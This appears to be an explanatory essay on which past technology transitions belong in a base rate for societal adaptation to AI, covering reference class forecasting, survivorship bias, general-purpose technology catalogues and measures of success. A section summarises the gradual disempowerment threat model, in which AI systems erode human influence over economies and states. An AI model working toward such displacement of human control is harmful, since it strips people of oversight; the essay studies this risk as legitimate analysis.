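# Which past technology transitions should count in a base rate for adapting to AI?

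## What is a base rate for adapting to technology, and why is it disputed?

The argument from past adaptation is a common reason for expecting that societies will cope with artificial intelligence (AI). People who make it point to steam power, electricity and computers. These technologies destroyed occupations and alarmed many who lived through their arrival, yet the countries that took them up are far richer today. In outline, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

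1. Past societies adapted to the major technologies that reached them.
2. AI is a major technology.
3. Therefore societies will probably adapt to AI.

"Adapted" means that a society adjusted to the technology well enough to count as a success by some measure. Most versions of the argument leave the measure unstated.

Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, writes in *The Gentle Singularity* that people can adapt "to almost anything" and that, "if history is any guide", they will find new things to do and new things to want. His example is how jobs changed after the industrial revolution, though he grants that whole classes of jobs will disappear. *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, puts the rise in median wages at 15 to 20 times or more. It credits competition, because firms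 that installed labour-saving machines had to cut prices once their rivals installed them too. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) lists past technologies from farming and iron through railroads and vaccines to computers. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, also treats history as a helpful guide to technology that feels unprecedented.

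Logicians call this form of reasoning a statistical syllogism: most members of a class have some property, this thing is a member, so it probably has the property. The reference class is the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome, such as ending well. In debates about AI, the cases usually involve a general-purpose technology, which spreads across much of an economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that use it.

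Few people dispute the second premise. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. The dispute is over the first premise and the step to the conclusion. The claim that "past societies adapted" implies a fraction, but people who rely on it seldom state the denominator.

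### The case for starting from a base rate

Psychology offers the best reason to start with a count of past cases, even though AI differs from a steam engine in many ways. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) observed that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Forecasters who take what they called the inside view predict by studying the plan at hand and imagining how it will unfold, while those who take the outside view set the details aside and ask how similar cases turned out.

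Their best-known illustration comes from Daniel Kahneman, whose account is reprinted in the forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*. In 1976 Kahneman was on a team writing a course on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. About a year into the work, he asked everyone to write down how many more months a complete draft would take. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked the team's curriculum expert to think of other teams that had reached the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up and that the rest, as far as he could recall, had taken seven to ten years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. The expert had known all this when he wrote down his own guess. The team carried on and finished about eight years later.

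One story is weak evidence. In an extract published by McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman called the accuracy of the expert's forecast a fluke that should not count in favour of the method. He argued only, on general grounds, that the outside view gives a rough idea of the outcome if the forecaster chooses the class properly. Experiments offer some support. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes a group of new college students who on average expected to outperform 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average expectation was 20% lower, though still too high.

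Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large building projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in that distribution. Rail projects had cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more, and seventy years of data showed no improvement. A planner with a new railway can start from the railway figure and raise the budget to match. The UK's transport ministry and Treasury adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, in *Reference class forecasting*, note that its use has since spread, while questions about its validity and limits remain open.

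Some of those limits matter a good deal for AI. Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view can miss unprecedented extreme outcomes, and that the right class is harder to find for new technologies. He thinks most projects avoid the second problem because they are new only to the people in charge. A city building its first tunnel, for example, can use data from cities that already have one. We have no such data from another civilisation that has been through AI. Even for ordinary projects, choosing the class takes judgment. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which sets out a five-step version of the procedure, describes the choice as both art and science. It calls collecting good data the hardest and slowest part.

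There is a good case for consulting the record of past technologies before trusting any optimistic or pessimistic story about AI. But *The Outside View isn't magic*, a forum post that praises this method as a remedy for late projects, points out that the result depends entirely on finding the right class of past cases.

### One event, many classes

Philosophers have known about this difficulty since the nineteenth century. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the English logician John Venn pointed out that any individual thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. He illustrated the problem with invented statistics, in which a stay in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. Both figures can be true, but if John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, his doctor would reach opposite conclusions about sending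 him to Madeira depending on which figure he used.

This is called the reference class problem. One event belongs to many classes, and different classes can give it different probabilities. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a working rule: use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For John Smith, that would be consumptive Englishmen who went to Madeira, if reliable statistics on them existed. The rule is sensible, but each detail a forecaster adds to the description leaves fewer cases to count, until John Smith is the only person who fits it.

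Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises for other main accounts of probability as well as for those that define it as a frequency. These include accounts that treat probability as a degree of belief, at least in the versions informative enough to guide anyone's reasoning. He thought that part of the problem dissolves once people accept that a probability is always relative to some condition. John Smith then has one probability of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he is consumptive, but no unconditional probability of benefiting. He still has to decide which probability to act on, and Hájek did not think that his proposal answered that practical question.

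The same applies to AI. There is a rate of adaptation given one catalogue of cases and a different rate given another, and writers on AI have put it into very different classes:

- ITIF compares AI with labour-saving machinery, a class with an excellent long-run record on wages.
- Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the fear of AI with earlier predictions of catastrophe, such as the warnings after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, or Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was heading for nuclear war. Those catastrophes did not arrive, so his class favours calm, though its members are prophecies and not technologies.
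- The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying to Altman, compares some possible outcomes with decapitation. Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, says that people cannot adapt to what kills them, or compete with something sufficiently more capable than they are. Whether AI belongs in that class is of course a large part of what people disagree about.
- The blog Jabberwocking allows only one case. There has been a single genuine Industrial Revolution, it turned out fine, and one success is a poor basis for predicting the next.

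More data might not settle the dispute. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A transport ministry, for example, forecasts the cost of many roads and bridges, and can learn over the years which way of grouping them gives the smallest errors. Someone forecasting how the world will adapt to AI will see only one outcome, too late to use it to choose a better grouping.

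### Cases that drop out of the sample

Even if everyone agreed on the class, the base rate could still be wrong, because the cases people remember may differ from the cases that occurred. Survivorship bias is the error that arises when cases that failed or disappeared are missing from the sample. Kahneman's expert avoided it by counting the teams that gave up. If he had instead looked up the history of every finished curriculum in a library, he would have learned that such projects take seven to ten years, but not that 40% of teams gave up, because those teams had produced no curriculum for him to find.

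Lists of technologies can contain the same error. Nearly everything on The Washington Times' list is still in daily use, which is why it comes so readily to mind. The list is also made up of inventions, although the conclusion drawn from it is about societies. It counts "ships" as a single success and leaves out the peoples who first encountered ocean-going ships when a foreign fleet arrived.

Leaving out cases can change a base rate substantially. In an invented example, a historian lists ten societies that went through a major technological change and judges that nine adapted, a base rate of 90%. A colleague then finds six more societies that went through comparable changes and failed to adapt. The base rate falls to nine in sixteen, or about 56%, even though the judgments about the original ten haven't changed.

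The size of the error depends on how much more easily successes get into the catalogue than failures do. Write *p* for the true share of successes, *s* for the chance that a success makes the list and *f* for the chance that a failure does. On average, the odds of success that a reader sees in the catalogue will be roughly

observed odds = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (*s* / *f*).

In the example, the true odds of success are 9 to 7. The first historian listed every success but only one failure in seven, so *s*/*f* is 7 and the odds in the catalogue are 9 to 1. If successes and failures had been equally likely to be listed, the ratio would have been 1 and the omissions would not have biased the odds, however many there were.

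That last point applies to pessimists too. A critic who searches only for forgotten disasters makes the first historian's mistake in reverse, because uneventful transitions are easy to forget. If a wider search found fourteen quiet successes alongside the six failures, the count would be 23 in 30, or about 77%. The fair procedure is to set the rule for what counts as a case before looking up the outcomes.

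### Three meanings of "representative"

Both sides say they want a representative set of cases, but "representative" has at least three meanings, which can lead to different sets.

A sample of past transitions can be representative in three ways. It can be drawn without regard to outcomes, it can cover the whole population of past transitions, or its members can resemble the case to be predicted, which here is AI. A transition is a period in which societies adopted a general-purpose technology or felt the effects of other societies adopting one.

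If the same sixteen invented societies are the whole population, full coverage gives a base rate of 9/16. If only four of the sixteen changes involved machines that took over mental work, and three of those four societies adapted, a forecaster who wants cases that resemble AI will report 75%. That figure is more relevant but also much more fragile, since judging one of those three a failure would lower it to 50%. A third forecaster draws four of the sixteen societies at random. This method has no tendency to leave out failures, but about 7% of such draws will contain four successes, and more than a quarter will contain none of the societies that resemble the AI case.

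A list of every documented transition looks complete, but it may still depend on outcomes, because societies that broke down may have left fewer documents. Choosing transitions for their similarity to AI can also make the list depend on outcomes. If a forecaster decides that only general-purpose technologies are similar enough, the list will exclude a technology that a society tried and abandoned, because it never spread through an economy.

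Flyvbjerg writes that a reference class must be broad enough for the statistics to be meaningful and narrow enough for the comparison to be a true one. A planner can usually meet both requirements with railways, because there are many of them and they are much alike. Technologies that transformed whole societies are few and differ enormously, so a forecaster has to give up some breadth or some comparability. The forecaster should then say which kind of representativeness a given figure has.

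### Gradual disempowerment

Much of the interest in this base rate comes from the hypothesis that humans could gradually lose influence over their economy, culture and states, without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a coordinated grab for power by AI systems. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that these institutions serve people tolerably well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because the institutions cannot run without human work, taxes and soldiers. As AI replaces that participation, the pressure to serve people weakens. Losses in one area make losses in the others more likely, and the result could be permanent and even include extinction. Kulveit and colleagues raise the objection that technological disruption has usually improved human welfare overall. They reply that it did so because economies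 and states still needed people throughout. Looms and calculators took over narrow tasks, and humans could move into others. If they are right, every success in the catalogue happened under a condition that AI may remove. Adding forgotten cases from the same period would not solve this problem, because those societies needed people too.

The historical record could also help show whether people are likely to let the process continue, which is a weaker point in the hypothesis. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they combine a slow loss of human influence with uninterrupted progress in AI. Past societies sometimes taxed, restricted or fought over new technologies while these were still spreading. A catalogue that included those episodes and recorded how often resistance changed the outcome would provide evidence on this question, but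 a list of inventions that everybody now uses cannot.

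## Which technologies count as general-purpose, and who has listed them?

Calculating a base rate for adapting to major technologies requires a list of those technologies. Economists have drawn up several, but they did so to explain economic growth, so their lists may be poor samples of past transitions.

### The criteria

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the term "general-purpose technology" in a 1992 working paper, which a journal published in 1995. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, take the three characteristics already mentioned from that paper and call them pervasiveness, improvement and innovation spawning. They count steadily lower costs for users as part of improvement.

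The combination matters because improvements in the technology encourage inventions in the sectors that use it, and those inventions encourage further improvements. Electricity in factories is the standard example. A steam-powered factory ran on a central drive shaft, and the machines that used the most power had to stand near it. Once manufacturers could fit each machine with its own electric motor, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* (2018), describe how this change, along with better machine tools, prepared the way for Ford's assembly line. Manufacturers who rebuilt their factories this way became customers for electricity, and having more customers in an area made it more profitable for power companies to lay cables there. As electricity became cheaper and more widely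 available, inventors had a reason to develop new electrical devices, such as washing machines and refrigerators.

Other inventions lack this loop. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses the light bulb as an example. Such an invention speeds up productivity growth while people are adopting it, but the boost to growth fades once the market is full. Output per hour then stays at its new, higher level.

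Richard Lipsey, Clifford Bekar and Kenneth Carlaw proposed four criteria for a general-purpose technology in 1998. It starts with much room for improvement, comes to have a wide variety of uses, works together with many existing or potential technologies, and complements the other inputs to production. The last criterion, which economists call Hicksian complementarity, means roughly that the technology makes workers, machines and materials more productive, so firms want more of them.

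By 2018 the same three economists had moved to six criteria:

1. The technology develops together with a cluster of others that support it, as computers help engineers to design the chips for better computers.
2. It makes many later inventions possible.
3. Some of those inventions transform the economy, and often politics and society too.
4. It has no close substitutes.
5. It has a wide array of applications.
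6. It starts out crude and grows more complex.

The fourth criterion, that the technology lacks a substitute, is the most contentious. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, would drop it and stay closer to the 1998 version. They point out that even electricity had a substitute, since gas companies competed with electricity companies for the household market in the 1930s. Bekar and his co-authors have in mind uses such as computers and electron microscopes, which nothing else could power. The disagreement is partly about how many of a technology's uses must lack a substitute.

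Everyone who lists general-purpose technologies accepts that being general-purpose is a matter of degree. Jovanovic and Rousseau note that most technologies have, to some extent, each of the three characteristics in their definition. Bekar and colleagues place general-purpose technologies at one end of a continuum, and compare the cut-off with the line economists draw between industries with a few firms and industries with many. A blurred cut-off can still be useful, but the number of past cases depends partly on where each author draws it.

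### The catalogue of 24

The fullest catalogue comes from Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar, in *Economic Transformations* (2005), who list 24 technologies.

| Technology | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Domestication of plants | 9000–8000 BC | Process |
| Domestication of animals | 8500–7500 BC | Process |
| Smelting of ore | 8000–7000 BC | Process |
| Wheel | 4000–3000 BC | Product |
| Writing | 3400–3200 BC | Process |
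| Bronze | 2800 BC | Product |
| Iron | 1200 BC | Product |
| Water wheel | Early Middle Ages | Product |
| Three-masted sailing ship | 15th century | Product |
| Printing | 16th century | Process |
| Steam engine | Late 18th century | Product |
| Factory system | Late 18th century | Organisation |
| Railway | Mid 19th century | Product |
| Iron steamship | Mid 19th century | Product |
| Internal combustion engine | Late 19th century | Product |
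| Electricity | Late 19th century | Product |
| Motor vehicle | 20th century | Product |
| Aeroplane | 20th century | Product |
| Mass production | 20th century | Organisation |
| Computer | 20th century | Product |
| Lean production | 20th century | Organisation |
| Internet | 20th century | Product |
| Biotechnology | 20th century | Process |
| Nanotechnology | 21st century | Product |

The entries are concentrated in recent centuries. The first ten are spread over more than 10,000 years, or about one every thousand years. The other 14 date from the late eighteenth century onwards, or about one every 17 years, and seven of them are from the twentieth century.

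Invention probably did speed up, but the catalogue also divides recent technologies more finely than ancient ones. Early railways and iron steamships ran on steam engines, cars and most early aeroplanes ran on internal combustion engines, and the internet is a network of computers. Merging those five entries with the technologies they relied on would leave 19 cases, nine of them modern. By contrast, the wheel has one entry, although potters and carters used it quite differently.

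Nanotechnology was a forecast when the book came out, and the book's authors still called it "emerging" in 2018, so it can't yet count as a success or a failure of adaptation.

### Shorter lists and larger units

Most writers use fewer cases. Jovanovic and Rousseau name steam, electricity, internal combustion and information technology as the technologies economists often classify as general-purpose. Kishtainy's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), an article in an International Monetary Fund magazine, discusses steam, electricity, and information and communications technology, with AI as a possible addition. Bekar and colleagues object that lists this short usually allow only one technology per era, so nobody can use them to study how general-purpose technologies overlap, compete and replace one another. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg had thought that every period had "a handful" of these technologies.

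The economist Carlota Perez counts something larger than a single technology. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) she identifies five revolutions, each of them a cluster of technologies, industries and infrastructure:

- mechanised cotton, wrought iron and canals, from 1771
- steam and railways, from 1829
- steel, electricity and heavy engineering, from 1875
- oil, cars and mass production, from 1908
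- information and telecommunications, from 1971

Her industrial revolution starts decades before her age of steam, and neither cotton machinery nor canals are among the 24. Each of her cycles lasts 50 to 60 years and includes a period of upheaval partway through, often with a burst financial bubble, while institutions catch up with the new technologies. Bekar and colleagues think her framework includes far too much to be the basis for a formal growth model. The breadth may be an advantage for a forecaster, because people in Victorian Britain had to adapt to railways, mines and factory cities at the same time, rather than to the steam engine alone.

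The shorter the list, the more a single verdict affects the base rate. Changing one verdict from success to failure would lower the rate by 33 percentage points on a list of three, by 20 on Perez's list of five and by about four on the list of 24. The long list looks more stable, but entries that depend on one another provide less information than the same number of independent entries.

### Borderline cases

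The factory system and lean production are ways of organising work. In the factory, according to the Open University's *Technological change and economic growth*, employers brought workers together for the first time under common supervision and strict discipline, used a central source of power, and spread their costs over a much larger output. Lipsey and his co-authors can include the factory system because they define technology as the ideas behind all activities that create economic value, a definition that covers forms of organisation as well as machines. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2006), in a review of *Economic Transformations*, questioned whether "factory production" is a technique at all.

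Lean production, a way of manufacturing with small stocks and parts that arrive just in time, has a weaker claim. Japanese carmakers made it famous, but older methods of mass production can make many of the same goods, so it is hard to see how it passes the test of having no close substitutes. Bekar and colleagues place just-in-time stock-keeping among the many techniques downstream of electricity, although under their definition a technology can be downstream of one general-purpose technology and still be another.

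Mokyr notes that electricity is an input into the production of many other goods, whereas a ship only moves things and a printing press only reproduces information. Bekar and colleagues respond with two definitions of a general-purpose technology. The narrow one requires many uses, while the broad one, which they prefer, requires only wide use across the economy. The narrow definition would exclude printing, the three-masted ship, the railway, the motor vehicle and the aeroplane. It would presumably also exclude the iron steamship, which would leave 18 of the 24 technologies.

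Gunpowder is not in the catalogue under either definition. It changed warfare and the power of states, and miners used it for blasting, but most trades had no use for it. Nuclear technology is also missing, although Vernon Ruttan, an economist who studied how military procurement affected American technology, counted nuclear energy as one of six general-purpose technologies in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006). Nuclear technology seems to fail the criteria of Lipsey and his co-authors, because reactors mainly supply electricity, which coal and gas plants also supply, and nuclear weapons have no broad economic use.

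These exclusions make sense in a theory of growth, but they are much harder to defend in a base rate for how societies cope, because the number of industries that use a technology is a poor guide to how much harm it can do.

### Measuring membership

Jovanovic and Rousseau tried to measure how pervasive a technology is. For electricity, they calculated the share of horsepower that came from electric motors in each of 15 American manufacturing industries. For information technology, they calculated the share of capital made up of computers and software in each of 62 sectors. They dated the start of each era to the year when the share reached 1% in the median sector, which was 1894 for electricity and 1971 for information technology. Electricity spread quickly and evenly until about 1929. Information technology spread less evenly, and some sectors made little use of it until after 1985, but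 its price fell at least 100 times as fast as electricity's.

The 1% rule is clearly better than choosing a famous invention and using its date. But it doesn't measure the same thing in every case, because the 1% can be a share of an industry's power or of a sector's capital. Bekar and colleagues also call the closing date for electricity arbitrary, since electricity kept making new inventions possible long after 1930.

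Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas used patents in 2004 to test whether electricity qualifies. A patent cites the earlier patents that it builds on, so a technology with a general purpose should collect later citations from many fields. They measured this with a Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each field's share of the citations:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ².

If a patent has ten later citations and all come from one field, *H* is 1. If two come from each of five fields, *H* is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2, which indicates a more general invention. Electricity patents scored as less general than patents in some other fields, especially chemicals. They also received fewer citations each, and those citations came sooner and then dwindled. Moser and Nicholas concluded that electricity did not meet the usual definitions of a general-purpose technology.

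Bekar and colleagues give several reasons for doubting this. An inventor who patents a refrigerator or a television does not cite electricity as something the invention depends on. Redesigning factories around electric motors transformed manufacturing, but much of that redesign was never patented. Some of the highly general "chemical" inventions, such as an electric contact made from a silver-copper alloy, were really parts of electrical systems. The data also left out computers and communications, two of the largest uses of electricity.

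They are persuasive about electricity, which hardly any industry in a rich country could do without by the period studied. However, they also argue that evidence can show a technology is general-purpose but usually cannot show that it isn't, because further research might always find the missing characteristics. They make an exception for simple items such as the screw, whose uses a researcher could list in full. If they are right, historians will find it much easier to add a technology to the catalogue than to remove one. By 2018 the three economists were also counting lasers, which were not among the 24.

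Productivity offers another kind of evidence. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of British output per worker, using a method called growth accounting. The method splits growth into a part that comes from giving workers more capital and a part that comes from greater efficiency. For stationary steam engines the calculation is roughly

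contribution = (steam's share of national income × growth of steam power per worker) + (yearly saving from cheaper steam power, as a share of national income).

Between 1870 and 1910, steam engines added about 0.14 percentage points a year to growth in output per worker. About 0.09 points came from greater use of steam, since horsepower per worker grew by 3.9% a year and steam engines earned about 2.2% of national income (0.022 × 3.9 ≈ 0.09). The other 0.05 points or so came from cheaper steam power. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0 in constant prices, which saved about £38 million on the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period. That saving was 1.84% of national income, or about 0.05 points a year over 40 years. Crafts made a similar estimate for railways and added the two together.

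| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

By comparison, information and communications technology added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth between 1974 and 1990. Steam spread slowly because for decades it saved its users little money. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830, when steam engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. The published version of the study, Crafts (2004), puts steam's peak effect on productivity growth about a hundred years after Watt's invention, once engineers had made high-pressure engines practical.

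The estimates leave out spillovers, such as the gains when better engines allowed manufacturers to concentrate in cities. Crafts thinks most of these also came after 1850, so including them would strengthen his point about timing. An economist who judged steam by its effect on growth in 1830, six decades after Watt's patent, would have left it off a list of general-purpose technologies, though it is on all the short lists now.

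The evidence on electricity varies by country. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) attributes a marked acceleration in American manufacturing after the First World War to a new kind of factory based on the electric dynamo. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) compares the United States with Britain, France, Germany and Japan. It finds no general boost from electric power and very different gains across countries, which it treats as a challenge to the whole theory.

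Bekar and colleagues reply that a surge in productivity is one possible effect of a general-purpose technology and should not be part of the definition. Lasers, for example, meet their six criteria but fitted so easily into the existing economy that they caused no great disruption. That is a fair answer on the definition, but the five-country comparison still matters for a base rate. Electricity had different results in different societies, which suggests that a forecaster would do better to count each society's experience of it separately.

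### Field's objection

The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2011 that the concept of a general-purpose technology is too loose. The cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, had only one purpose but arguably had large effects on productivity, while the felt-tip pen is in some sense general-purpose but barely matters. He also questioned whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing are similar enough to support any general lesson. In his view, the steam turbine made commercial electric power possible, though other writers had singled out the dynamo as the start of the electrical age.

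Bekar and colleagues rule out the felt-tip pen because it has many close substitutes. They concede that their 2005 book's treatment of the dynamo seemed to put too much weight on one invention and one date. They now describe a general-purpose technology as an evolving body of knowledge, which rarely has a definite beginning or end. They also agree that the category hides many differences between steam, electricity and computers. Every abstraction does this, they argue, and economists should judge this one by whether it helps them build better models of growth.

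The reply works well as a defence of a tool for growth theory, but it gives much less support to the argument from past adaptation. A category can be useful in a growth model even if people fared very differently under each technology in it, so success in modelling is no evidence that these technologies make a good reference class. Bekar and his co-authors also make a large concession in their answer on the cotton gin when they say that nothing in their theory prevents other technologies from having some of the same effects. A forecaster who cares about effects on society would then need a separate reason to leave those technologies out.

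### Failed technologies and failed societies

Under all these definitions, a technology gets onto the list only if it spread widely and kept improving. The 1998 criteria require that a technology "comes to be widely used". Bekar and colleagues note that the electronic computer was clearly not general-purpose in 1950 and clearly was by 1990. A technology that stalled where computers were in 1950 is therefore not on the list.

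Hydrogen fuel cells had many characteristics of a general-purpose technology, but as of 2018 nobody had made them efficient enough to spread through the economy. According to Cave and colleagues, the market can also settle on the worse of two competing candidates. Slow uptake can leave a technology with so few users that nobody invents much to go with it, and it may die out. In several models of economic growth, a promising candidate can fail, but the catalogues of general-purpose technologies include only candidates that succeeded.

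This is survivorship bias among technologies, and it would badly distort an estimate of how often promising inventions transform economies. Its effect on a base rate for adaptation is less obvious, because a technology can succeed while a society that encounters it is ruined. For example, when Bekar and colleagues explain why the three-masted sailing ship qualifies as a general-purpose technology, they cite the European colonisation of the Americas, Australia and parts of Africa and Asia, and a trading system that carried enslaved people from West Africa to the colonies. These effects count as evidence that the ship was a general-purpose technology, even though the colonised and enslaved people fared badly. A forecaster who used the narrow definition would leave this case out of the base rate.

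Leaving out failed technologies biases the rate of adaptation only if the technologies that spread were easier or harder for societies to adapt to than the ones that failed. They may have been easier, because people tend to give up a technology that makes them poorer, and the requirement of Hicksian complementarity favours technologies that made other inputs, including labour, more productive. But some technologies spread because they gave their users power over other people, who had no choice. Many failed candidates would also add little to the record, since a society has almost nothing to adapt to when hardly anyone uses a technology, as with the fuel cell.

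The longest catalogue's purpose is a more direct source of bias. Lipsey and colleagues set out to explain how the West grew rich through the technologies that transformed it over 10,000 years. Mokyr observes that they have few qualms about being "Whiggish" or "Eurocentric", by which he means that they treat history largely as the story of how the West succeeded. Anyone who starts with the societies that grew rich and works back to their technologies will find that those societies adapted. A forecaster can still take the names and dates of technologies from the catalogue, but would have to look up which societies each one reached, including those whose fate Lipsey and colleagues did not try to explain.

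## What would it mean for a society to have adapted successfully?

After identifying the societies that each technology reached, a forecaster still has to decide which ones adapted. This requires an outcome variable, the measured result used to classify each case as a success or a failure. A society can do well on one outcome variable and badly on another, so the choice of variable can change the base rate as much as the choice of cases does.

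### Four kinds of outcome

Most measures of success concern one of four things: survival, average welfare, the distribution of gains and losses, or control over collective decisions. The table gives a usable measure for each, with a threshold for counting a case as a failure.

| Outcome | Measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Survival of the group or its institutions | Number of original members and descendants alive; whether the group's main institutions still work | Deaths halve the group within 30 years, or its institutions collapse |
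| Average welfare | Life expectancy and real income per person | Either is lower after 30 years than at the start |
| Distribution | Real income of groups named in advance | A group with at least 1% of the population is 10% poorer after 30 years |
| Control | Share of adults who can help to remove a government | The share falls by a quarter and stays down for 30 years |

These thresholds are conventions, and a forecaster could reasonably choose others. The forecaster should set them and name the groups before looking up the outcomes, as with the rule for what counts as a case. Without the 1% minimum, losses to the owners of a single bankrupt firm could make a whole transition count as a failure.

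The right threshold for survival depends on the size of the population. In *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Muehlhauser asked how many deaths might undo the gains of industrialisation worldwide. He started from the First World War and the 1918 flu pandemic, which together killed about 4.1% of the world's population without lastingly changing the trend. He multiplied that by four and rounded down to 15%, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. A single society can lose a larger share and recover, as much of Europe did after the Black Death, so the table sets the threshold at half the society's population.

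Control is the hardest of the four to measure. The right to vote is only a rough proxy, because governments can rig elections and people without a vote can still strike, riot or refuse to pay taxes.

### What the long-run indexes leave out

Muehlhauser compared the Industrial Revolution with every other big event since 1000 BC on six measures: life expectancy, GDP per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy use per person, war-making capacity and the share of people living in a democracy. All six improved sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy had probably stayed between 25 and 30 years for most of history, and by 2000 it was about 36 years higher than its pre-industrial peak. World GDP per person ranged from roughly $90 to $200 (in 1990 dollars) until 1800, then reached $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. No other event in recorded history came close to changing these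 measures as much. He assumes that industrialisation caused most of the improvement, but grants that this assumption may well be wrong.

It is an impressive result for average welfare but bears much less on the other three families. Muehlhauser wanted to include the share of people who were not enslaved, which he thought might be the best measure of political freedom, but gave up because the data do not exist and forms of bondage varied so much. He also left out inequality, because he doubted that global income inequality was a good guide to well-being and had no long-run figures for inequality within countries. He omitted happiness and social ties for lack of data as well.

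Four of his measures are also world averages, which hardly change when a small people disappears. Even the Black Death, which by his estimate killed 9.7% of the world's population, did not change the long-run trend.

His figures for energy and war-making come from the historian Ian Morris, who built an index to explain how the West came to dominate the world. Morris (2010), in *Social Development*, defines social development as a group's ability to master its physical and intellectual environment to get things done. The index has four traits: energy capture, organisation (for which he uses the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. The society with the highest value for a trait in the year 2000 gets 250 points, and every other society gets points in proportion:

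points = 250 × (society's value ÷ highest value in 2000).

Americans captured about 230,000 kilocalories of energy per person per day in 2000, which earned the West 250 points. The leading Western countries captured about 92,000 in 1900, which gives 250 × 92,000 ÷ 230,000 = 100 points.

Morris warns that a high score implies nothing about whether people were happier or worthier, or about what harm development did to them. For example, war-making capacity in the West grew about fiftyfold over the twentieth century, which raised the West's score on that measure from roughly 5 points to 250. This growth in destructive power accounts for nearly a quarter of the 1,000 points available in 2000.

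The index also follows whichever region is ahead. Morris scores a Western "core" that lay in the central Mediterranean in AD 200, in the eastern Mediterranean by 300 and in the United States by 2000. His estimate of Western energy capture falls by less than 2% between 400 and 500, the century in which the western Roman Empire collapsed, because by then he was measuring the eastern Mediterranean. This method makes sense for comparing the most developed parts of East and West, but as a record of adaptation it has survivorship bias, since a region that falls behind drops out of the calculation.

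Composite measures of well-being cover more ground. The OECD's *How Was Life?*, a 2014 report by economic historians for a club of mostly rich countries, follows ten dimensions of life since 1820, including wages, height, schooling, personal security, political institutions, and income and gender inequality. For the second volume, Rijpma, in *A composite view on inequality and well-being*, combined ten national averages into one score and four kinds of inequality into another. His statistical model assumes that one hidden quantity, well-being, lies behind all the indicators of a country's average condition:

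indicator = loading × well-being + error.

An indicator has a high loading when it moves closely with the others. Life expectancy has a loading of 0.99 and average years of schooling 0.95, while the homicide rate has −0.13. In the separate inequality score, income inequality has a loading of 0.17 and inequality in education 0.87.

Rijpma finds great progress everywhere. He concludes that no country in 2000 did worse than the United States, the best performer, had done in 1820, although his table puts Nigeria very slightly below that mark. He acknowledges that an indicator capturing a unique part of well-being may get a low weight because it does not move with the rest. This is a serious problem for finding hidden failures, because a society that loses one important thing while everything else improves will still get a good score. The inequality score is also biased, because schooling and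 lifespan have practical limits, and gaps in them shrink almost automatically as averages approach those limits.

### Gains that could pay for the losses

Economists have two standard tests for whether a change is an improvement overall. The first is whether it is a Pareto improvement, meaning that it makes some people better off and nobody worse off. Probably no major technology has ever passed this test, because someone's skills or land always lose value.

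Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a weaker test in 1939. Feldman's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* explains that a change passes if the winners could in theory compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead, even if they never pay. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which hurt landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought that whether to compensate the landowners was a political question on which economists had no special authority.

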